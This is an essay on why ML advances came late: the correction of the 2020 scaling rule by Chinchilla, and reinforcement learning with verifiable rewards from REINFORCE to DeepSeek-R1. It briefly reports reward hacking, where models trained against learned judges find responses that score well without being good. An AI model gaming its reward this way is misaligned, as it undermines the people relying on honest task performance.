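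Many developers have made this trade. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) called such long training of medium-sized models increasingly common, and *Agentic Large Language Models* described the same practice in 2026. This practice does not mean that the 2022 analysis was wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that its main results survive sizable perturbations. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) used the 2020 and 2022 formulas to predict the loss of models with ratios of tokens to parameters outside those used for fitting. The 2022 formula explained 78% of the variation on average, compared with 50% for the 2020 formula.

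### Where the 2020 rule went wrong

Two groups worked out the causes in 2024. Porian and colleagues reproduced the wrong answer on modern software, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and then removed one suspected cause after another. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text.

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
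| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The original study's own raw exponent was 0.88. The famous 0.73 came after its authors had corrected for batch size on paper.

The biggest cause of the error was that Kaplan and colleagues left a language model's first and last layers out when they counted its computation. The first layer, the embedding, is a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The last layer turns the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They left both out because this gave a cleaner trend across networks of different depths. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but the last layer accounts for around 90% of the computation in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained.

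Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed mathematically why leaving out embeddings biases the exponent. If a network keeps its proportions as it grows, its embedding grows with its width and everything else grows with the cube of its width. A very small model is mostly embedding, so its total size grows only as the cube root of the size that the 2020 study counted. This replaces α with α/3 in the formula, which raises the exponent from β/(α + β), or 0.51, to β/(α/3 + β), or 0.76. When Pearce and Song used the 2022 formula to simulate the 2020 study's range of model sizes, they got 0.74 to 0.78, depending on the constants. They then trained five models with fewer than five million parameters each, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

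The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, rises from near zero. In the 2020 study, it lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Small models needed less text than that for their whole training, so they had to train for too long just to get past the warm-up. This made it look as though small compute budgets required a lot of text and larger ones only slightly more. The batch size caused a similar problem because every update used about half a million tokens, so the best small runs consisted of only a few hundred updates.

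DeepMind's own explanation of the error was mostly wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the 2020 study's learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate later in training, because it was not matched to the length of each run. Matching it moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Pearce and Song also found that the decay schedule mattered little. DeepMind's researchers avoided the real problems mainly by counting all the parameters and using larger models, where fixed settings do less harm.

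### Oversight, or a problem that had only just begun to matter

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests two reasons for the delay in finding the error. It may not have made much difference until training runs became huge, after which researchers found it fairly soon. Exposing it also required many massive training runs, which were very expensive.

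The first reason is largely right. The two rules agree at around 10²⁰ FLOP, and at 10²¹ FLOP, following the 2020 rule wastes only about 10% of the compute by the corrected formula. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute. A developer working at these scales had little to gain from a better rule. DeepMind published the correction 22 months after the GPT-3 paper.

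The second reason describes how DeepMind found the error, but there was a way that took much less compute. Each of Porian and colleagues' experiments with a fixed learning-rate schedule used 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and tuning the settings used another 2.0 × 10²⁰. Together that is about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. OpenAI used 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train the smallest model in the GPT-3 paper. By the figures in the table, GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG together used about 9 × 10²³ FLOP more than they needed to reach their losses, over 2,000 times the compute for the experiment and its tuning.

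A lack of data doesn't explain the delay either, at least at DeepMind. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on the same collection of text as Gopher, and had used only 300 billion tokens of it for Gopher.

The original paper also contained warnings. Kaplan and colleagues noted that Hestness's group had found the opposite pattern, with data needing to grow faster than the model. They acknowledged that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs. They also found a contradiction in their own results, because if developers kept following the rule, the predicted loss would eventually fall below what such a small amount of text could support. They estimated that this would happen at very roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days (about 10²⁴ FLOP), which they described as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days later that year.

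Hindsight makes the cheap experiment look easier than it was. Porian and colleagues knew which answer they were trying to reproduce, and they tuned their settings for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, although they give reasons to think that this had little effect on the result. The error was also hard to see, because in their reproduction of the 2020 setup, a power law with the wrong exponent fitted the measurements almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999. A researcher in 2020 would have needed some other reason to distrust the result, which came from a leading laboratory.

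Even so, the delay was mostly due to neglect. Porian and colleagues used about as much compute as the original study, so the error could have been corrected by January 2020, at least two years before it was. The mistake in DeepMind's formula also lasted two years, and four people found it using a published figure, which is further evidence that the field lacked checking rather than compute. But for most of the first delay, correcting the error would have brought a gain of only 1.6 to 3 times, and only for the few groups training the largest models. The case therefore supports the idea that moderate improvements are always waiting to be found, with new ones replacing the old every few years, but gives little support to the idea that large ones go unnoticed for decades.

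## How reinforcement learning for reasoning works and what came before it

The Chinchilla result changed how developers trained base models. A large improvement in late 2024 came from a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers had a finished base model attempt problems with checkable answers many times, and trained it to favor the kinds of attempts that reached the correct answer. The method takes only a few lines to describe, and researchers had published most of its parts by 2022, so it is an obvious candidate for an idea that came late.

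### The procedure of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model of this kind, but OpenAI disclosed little about its training. The clearest account of the method in a simple form comes from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Their team at DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. They showed it no worked examples of reasoning. To produce the model they called R1-Zero, they repeated five steps:

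1. Take a problem in mathematics, programming, science or logic, and put it in a template that asks for the reasoning first and the answer second.
2. Sample 16 different responses from the current model.
3. Check each final answer with a program, which compares it with the known answer or runs the code against tests. A correct answer earns a reward. A smaller program checks that the reasoning stands between the right markers, and this earns a reward too.
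4. Compare each response's reward with the average for its group.
5. Adjust the parameters so that the better responses become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek's name for steps 4 and 5 is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If the G responses to a problem earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that all 16 responses follow the format, so that part of the reward cancels out, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct response then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58.

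| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect on training, but the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will include a success. If it solves the problem once in a thousand tries, only about 1.6% will. The method therefore needs problems the base model can already solve occasionally.

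For step 5, let ρᵢ be the probability of response i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximizes the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ

The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes any benefit from making a good response much more likely at once. Dᵢ penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy, and β is the small weight on this penalty (0.001 for R1-Zero). DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 updates, so the penalty slowed change without preventing it.

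Each update used 16 responses to each of 32 problems, so the run's 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million responses. The team sampled a fresh batch from the latest model every 16 updates. They did not use neural networks to grade answers to reasoning problems, because a model trained for long against a learned judge tends toward reward hacking, which means finding responses that score well without being good.

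### What the training achieved

The main test was the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students. During training, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. A longer version of the same paper with appendices, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports a score of 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the same base model after more conventional further training.

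The responses also grew longer as training went on, although the model was not explicitly rewarded for length. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. After 8,200 updates, the team raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added training stages for its public model, R1, that used human-edited examples and models trained to score helpfulness. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, so these stages added little in mathematics. It also solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which makes it unlikely that the 2024 result came mainly from memorized answers.

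Length seems to help because later text can correct earlier text. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Giving GPT-4o 16 attempts and taking a majority vote used more tokens in total than R1 but barely improved its score, because no attempt could build on the others.

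### The forerunners, 1992 to 2024

The basic update rule is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 for any network that chooses its outputs at random. After each output, the parameters θ change by

Δθ = α(r − b) × ∂ log p(output)/∂θ

where r is the reward, α sets the size of the step and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. Williams proved that these changes raise the expected reward on average. R1-Zero's rule is much the same, with the group mean as the baseline, a division by the standard deviation, and limits on how far the model can move.

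In October 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They trained GPT-3 models on human solutions, then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution's final answer was correct. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion parameters without one. But the verifier only chose among solutions, and the model that wrote them was not trained on its correct solutions.

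A month later, Maxwell Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained models of up to 137 billion parameters to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" before answering. These models could add numbers perfectly at the lengths they had practiced and did well on longer ones, while models trained to answer directly did neither. The training steps came from a fixed procedure, so someone had to know the solution method in advance.

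Zelikman, Wu and colleagues removed that requirement in *STaR* (March 2022). They prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with about ten worked examples and had it reason through thousands of questions. When the model failed, they told it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, retrained the original model on it, and repeated the loop. GPT-J reached 72.5% on a test of common sense, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that was trained on the answers alone. On additions of up to five digits, it reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% when trained without reasoning.

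The researchers recognized that this loop approximates reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE terms, a correct answer has weight 1 and a wrong one has weight 0, so the model imitates its successes but never learns to avoid its failures. The approach was known well enough by December 2022 that *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, had a subsection on models that improve themselves this way.

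The early work most similar to R1-Zero is DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, November 2022), which used a 70-billion-parameter base model from the Chinchilla work. One version of the system used only the final answers to the GSM8K problems, plus five worked examples in the prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on the correct ones, and repeated this for up to five rounds. With majority voting, the error rate fell from 41.5% to 23.5%, almost as low as the 22.3% from imitating human solutions. Cobbe's 175-billion-parameter system had an error rate of 45.0%, and STaR's small model had an error rate of 89.3%.

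*Let's Verify Step by Step*, published in May 2023 by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, trained a verifier to judge each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Human labelers provided the training data by judging about 800,000 steps in solutions by a model based on GPT-4. The verifier picked a correct solution for 78% of a sample of problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 72% for a verifier trained only on final answers. This work, too, used the verifier to choose solutions and not to train the model that wrote them.

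Two papers in early 2024 came close to the later recipe. In January, researchers at ByteDance published ReFT, which first trained a model to imitate worked solutions and then applied PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, with a reward for correct final answers. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K by about ten percentage points over imitation alone. In February, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO. For each question, the researchers sampled 64 responses of up to 1,024 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with a learned reward model. Accuracy on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

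OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December. It reported that the full o1 solved 79.2% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. No published work from the previous three years had produced a gain that large.

### Why many researchers expected to need more machinery

A reward for the final answer is a single number for a response that may run to thousands of tokens, so it contains little information and does not identify which step went wrong. Shao and colleagues, some of whom later worked on R1, wrote that such a reward "may not be sufficient and efficient" for complex mathematics. The usual remedy was a process reward model, which scores each step.

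Evidence also suggested that rewarding final answers could teach bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues asked people to check the steps of solutions that had reached the right answer. They found mistakes in 19.8% of these solutions from the model trained only on final answers and 11.4% from the model trained to imitate human solutions, although the ratings were noisy. *Let's Verify Step by Step* then showed that judging each step also led to more correct answers than judging only the final answer, which made a strong case for step-by-step feedback.

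The case for using tree search in reasoning came from board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero explored many possible continuations of a game, used a trained network to estimate which positions were promising, and learned from the moves the search selected. Reasoning looks similar because a solution is also a sequence of choices with a result at the end.

DeepSeek tried both approaches and gave up on them, though *DeepSeek-R1* notes that others might still make them work. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct, and using a trained model to judge steps led to reward hacking. Search was difficult because text has far more possible continuations than chess. Limiting the search left the model stuck on mediocre solutions, and the team could not train a network to judge partial solutions well enough to guide the search.

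Long responses remove part of the difficulty. A model that can detect a mistake and go back carries out a kind of search within a single response, with no separate program to manage it. This also makes partial solutions harder to score, because the model may correct a bad step later. Over millions of responses, training makes steps that tend to precede correct answers more likely, even if no one labels them.

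In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were correct, and found that its scores agreed more closely with human judgments of the reasoning steps than with the final-answer labels. They called this somewhat surprising and warned that it might depend on the dataset, but it was a reason to think that final answers held more information about reasoning than most people assumed.

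### What was new in 2024

| Work | Base model | Reward during training | Responses per problem in each round | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues, 2022 | 6 billion parameters | Correct final answer | 1, and another with a hint after a failure | Arithmetic, common sense, school word problems |
| Uesato and colleagues, 2022 | 70 billion | Correct final answer | 96 | School word problems |
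| Shao and colleagues, 2024 | 7 billion | Learned reward model | 64 | School and competition mathematics |
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | Correct final answer and format | 16 | Competition mathematics, programming, science, logic |

The choice between GRPO and PPO made little difference to performance. GRPO's practical advantage is that it uses less memory and computation than PPO, which needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. When DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse with one setting at its usual value, but came close to GRPO once the team tuned that setting. A group that tried PPO in 2023 with the usual settings could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning was not worth the trouble.

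The reward was not new either. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that learning from whether an answer is correct is "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning." He helped coin the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in late 2024 for Tülu 3, a project that used PPO with this kind of reward while preserving the model's other abilities. In his account, earlier methods either did not scale as far or improved mathematics and programming while worsening general performance.

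The number of attempts had not grown much either. The DeepMind experiment ran five rounds of 96 solutions to 7,118 training problems, or 3.4 million in total, so it may have generated almost two thirds as many responses as R1-Zero's training did. But those responses were much shorter. GSM8K problems need only two to eight steps, so a solution takes a few lines and a model gains little by writing more. Shao and colleagues also cut off their model's responses at 1,024 tokens, one thirty-second of R1-Zero's initial limit. The increase in scale therefore came mostly from longer attempts at harder problems.

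Longer attempts were not enough without a good base model. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their responses grew longer but became repetitive, and neither model made meaningful progress on the AIME. The method worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. The smallest of these, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 updates, well short of R1-Zero's 77.9%.

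Model size is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics. It reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. The text Qwen2-Math-7B was originally trained on may have mattered more than its size. DeepSeek-V3-Base was also trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. It might have learned from those pages some of the reasoning that reinforcement learning then appeared to discover. Qwen2-Math-7B cannot have learned o1-style reasoning this way, because it came out a month before o1. Its gain suggests that the method does not depend on copying an earlier reasoning model.

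The new elements in 2024 were therefore a base model good enough to solve hard problems occasionally and the decision to train it at length with reinforcement learning. Base models improved gradually, and how much of the delay was due to neglect depends on whether those of 2022 or 2023 were already good enough. The lengthy training required models that could handle long texts, but otherwise developers only had to choose to do it.

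### The effect on the pace of progress

Other developers adopted the method quickly. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025, including DeepSeek's. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called R1 "quite influential" in that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models.

Broad measures of capability also show the change. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90%. The research group METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and its trend sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have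 AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

The timing fits this explanation only loosely. The index changed slope five months before o1 appeared, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are uncertain, which makes the earlier slope uncertain too. Epoch AI also finds that since September 2024 the best scores have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models trained without reinforcement learning for reasoning. That gap probably exaggerates the effect of the method, because developers who had a reasoning model also put their best base models, data and engineers into it. But even if reinforcement learning, using an update rule from 1992, accounts for only half of the acceleration, it did far more for the field than correcting the balance between model size and data.

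## Could reinforcement learning for reasoning have worked years before 2024?

The idea behind o1 was familiar before OpenAI released the model. By 2022 researchers knew that language models answer better when a prompt asks them to think step by step, and developers were using reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful. Combining the two was an obvious next step, and people discussed it many times in 2022 and 2023. The reasoning models that followed o1 needed no elaborate search and no new architecture. OpenAI may have been busy with ChatGPT, but DeepMind and several well-funded startups could have tried the idea on a large scale. It is puzzling that nobody released such a model until late 2024.

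John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of PPO, thought that with full hindsight a few people could have built a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019, according to *John Schulman*, TeamDay's summary of his December 2025 interview. He was talking about ordinary language models, not about training them to reason, but reinforcement learning needs a capable base model to start from. If the base models of 2022 were too weak, researchers had not neglected the method, because it lacked a prerequisite. But if Schulman is right, capable base models may themselves have arrived later than necessary.

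### The capability floor

GRPO learns only from problems on which a model both succeeds and fails. If the model solves a problem with probability p and makes G independent attempts, the chance that the group contains at least one of each is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

Here (1 − p)^G is the chance that every attempt fails, and p^G is the chance that every attempt succeeds. With R1-Zero's 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per update, the formula gives these figures:

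| Success rate p | Groups with a learning signal | Useful problems per update, out of 32 | Attempts for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.05 | 6,900 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.5 | 693 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 5 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 26 | 7 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 32 | 1 |

Most of the computation contributes to learning at a success rate of 10%, but at 0.1%, about 60% of updates would contain no useful problem. Training therefore hardly gets started below a certain level of ability.

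The floor is not a sharp limit, because a developer can make more attempts per problem, using compute in proportion to 1/p, or start with easier problems and hope that the improvement carries over to harder ones. But p can be extremely small for long problems. If a model gets each step right with probability s and cannot repair its mistakes, it completes n steps with probability sⁿ. With s = 0.7, it solves a five-step school problem 17% of the time and a thirty-step competition problem about once in 44,000 attempts. With s = 0.9, the rates are 59% and 4%. The same improvement in the base model makes success 3.5 times as likely on the school problem and nearly 1,900 times as likely on the competition problem, so the date when reinforcement learning could first have worked needs to be estimated separately for each kind of problem.

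*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a small experiment in which one pass of GRPO through the GSM8K school math problems, on a machine with eight GPUs, raised a model's average success rate from 21% to 37.5%. But the rate barely changed on test problems that the model had never solved in 50 attempts before training.

### What the base model has to bring

Guo and colleagues attributed the failure of their early experiments on small models to the models' limited capacity, and advised other researchers to use large ones. But small models can learn to reason at length by imitation. The same team trained existing small models on 800,000 examples that R1 had generated, without reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters then solved 55.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, and a Llama model with 8 billion solved 50.4%. Small models could apparently carry out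 this way of reasoning but had trouble discovering it by trial and error.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, investigated what allows reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. They trained two base models of the same size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores and went through 250 steps of PPO, with four attempts per problem. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. After about 30 steps, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, as it increasingly checked its results and gave up on failing approaches. Llama rarely did either. Even the far larger Llama-3.1-70B seldom backtracked before reinforcement learning, so size alone did not produce the habit.

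To test whether these habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that included checking and backtracking. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as solutions with right ones, provided they showed the habits. Training on filler of the same length left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer output alone was not enough.

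A second version of the test used more general text. The researchers searched web pages about mathematics for the same habits and found that backtracking and checking were infrequent even there. They collected pages that contained them, had a larger Qwen model rewrite each page as a question, a train of thought and an answer, and further trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen, while similar text without the habits did little. The extra text was less than a millionth of what DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) also uses targeted extra pretraining to repair failures of reinforcement learning.

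These results make it harder to argue that the method needed the base models of 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not exist in 2022, but people could have written the solutions by hand, since they did not need to be correct. A short program that plays Countdown by trial and error could also have printed its failed attempts, much as Nye's team generated scratchpad steps in 2021. However, Llama-3.2-3B is itself a 2024 model, with 2024 training data, and Countdown needs little mathematical knowledge. The experiment shows that missing habits are easy to add to a model that can already do the individual steps, but a 2022 model may have lacked that ability as well as the habits.

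### Whether the training adds new abilities

How much an older model could have gained depends on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured models' pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

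In another of their runs, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. Base models could also solve almost every AIME problem that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, but loses some rare ones. Imitating a stronger model did not have this limit, since a model trained on R1's output beat its own base model at every k.

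Lucky guesses complicate the comparison. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved less than 5% of the time. After excluding one unclear case, they found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution to five of six such AIME problems. This is good evidence that the base model already had the ability, though it comes from very few problems.

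Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. They counted an attempt as a success only if a small model distilled from R1 judged both the answer and the reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 AIME, which was held after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on two easier problem sets, and on Minerva the training brought no improvement. The judge makes mistakes, so the researchers ran it several times on each solution and read some of the disputed cases themselves.

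Their theory explains how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed responses reach it 5% of the time by luck. Flawed reasoning then accounts for about 85% of the right answers. Training still favors correct reasoning because, measured against the group average, a response with correct reasoning has an expected advantage of +3.6 and a flawed one −0.04. The argument assumes that groups are large, that the model already reasons correctly some of the time, and that correct reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning.

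Programming should provide clearer evidence, because a program rarely passes all its tests by guesswork, but the results conflict. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming as in mathematics. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of their paper, found that a trained model kept its lead on most versions of a programming benchmark, even with many attempts. However, its training started from a model that had already learned to imitate R1, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary base model could gain.

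Neither side claims that reinforcement learning can start from nothing, but they disagree about how far it can improve a model. If Yue and colleagues are right, it could have made a 2022 model reliable only on problems that the model already solved occasionally. That would still have been valuable, because turning occasional successes into regular ones is most of what users noticed in o1. Without such training, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because this method can't identify correct answers that are rare.

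### One training example and random rewards

Some experiments produced large gains from almost no information, which raises doubts about what the models learned from training. In 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a sample of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Much of the rise came from better formatting, because the grading program often could not read the untrained model's answers. The researchers estimated that the improvement beyond formatting was about nine percentage points.

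In the same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, without regard to its answers, and its MATH500 score still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recounts that rewards for wrong answers or for format alone also worked on this model, but did much less for Llama 3 and for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to Shao's team, random rewards helped because GRPO's clipping rule slightly favors responses that the model already tends to give, and Qwen's existing tendencies happened to be good ones.

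Nikhil Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores in several such papers with other measurements of the same models before this training, and found that the papers' scores were often much too low. A poor prompt or a short response limit can make a base model look weak, and training then gets the credit for fixing it. The survey also points out that Qwen2.5's web data probably overlapped with the test problems, in which case almost any further training might have helped the model recall memorized answers.

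These findings undermine many of the gains that small laboratories reported on MATH500 in 2025, but they cast much less doubt on DeepSeek's results. Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before o1, scored 18.1% on the 2025 AIME after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, while Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 4.6%. The competition took place months after the model's release, so the model cannot have memorized the problems. Formatting is also unlikely to explain the gap, since Alibaba had already trained its version to present answers properly.

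The large differences in results between models matter most for the question of timing. If training on a single problem or a random signal is enough to produce an ability, the base model must already have had it. A reinforcement learning experiment on Qwen2.5 is therefore weak evidence of how the same experiment would have turned out on a model from 2022.

### How model-written text may have prepared newer models

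One reason for the difference may be what the web contained. People who publish a solution usually leave out the false starts, checking and backtracking that led to it, which fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that such behavior is scarce in mathematical web pages. A base model that learns from this text will write the same kind of short, tidy solution. If it almost never writes "this doesn't work, so try another way," reinforcement learning has almost nothing of that kind to reward.

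After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people began posting many chatbot answers online. These answers tend to spell out every step because developers had trained the chatbots to explain themselves. Developers also generated such text deliberately, as when Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write mathematical training data for Qwen2.5. DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included such text only from the web, but Guo and colleagues think that exposure to a large amount of written reasoning helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

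Text of this kind helps a model reach the capability floor by raising p before reinforcement learning starts. It may do so by making single steps more reliable and by making the model more likely to notice a mistake. Nobody has measured how large the effect is. Qwen2-Math-7B cannot have copied o1, but it may have benefited from ordinary chatbot answers, which had been spreading for 21 months when it came out.

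The direct test would be to apply the 2025 method to a base model from 2022 or earlier. Several such models have public weights, including GPT-J and Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The best subject would be the original base version of GPT-4, though only OpenAI could test it. It was far more capable than any public model of its time, and most of its training text dates from before September 2021, when the web contained hardly any chatbot answers.

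### The earliest feasible dates

Without that test, the dates have to be estimated from what older models could do before any reinforcement learning. For simple arithmetic, OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 got about 9% of five-digit additions right when it had to answer at once. At that rate, 79% of groups of 16 attempts would contain both a success and a failure, and a program can produce and check unlimited sums. In Cobbe's October 2021 experiments on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a GPT-3 model trained on human solutions made 100 attempts at each problem. A verifier picked out a correct answer for 55% of the problems, so the model must have solved at least that share at least once.

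The method could have worked on simple arithmetic from mid-2020 and on school word problems by late 2021. Researchers first used it on these easier problems between a few months and two years after it became feasible. Zelikman and colleagues published STaR in March 2022, and DeepMind's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model followed in November. Lambert lists further attempts before o1, including TRICE in 2023, which also used known answers as its reward, and VinePPO, whose setup was closer to that of modern reasoning models. Other attempts rewarded programs that ran correctly.

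Yet none of this work led to anything like o1. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the older methods plateaued after a few rounds, and the models did not learn to use longer responses well. School problems gave the models little reason to write longer responses, so the lack of a breakthrough before 2024 does not prove that the base models could not have supported one.

It is harder to say when reinforcement learning could first have worked on competition mathematics. In June 2022, Google's Minerva solved about a third of the MATH problems on single attempts, far above the minimum success rate that reinforcement learning needs. But the models of that time usually handled only a few thousand tokens at once, too few for responses as long as R1's. A researcher in 2022 could probably have shown a gain like the five points that *DeepSeekMath* reported with short responses, but that gain would not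 have looked like a breakthrough.

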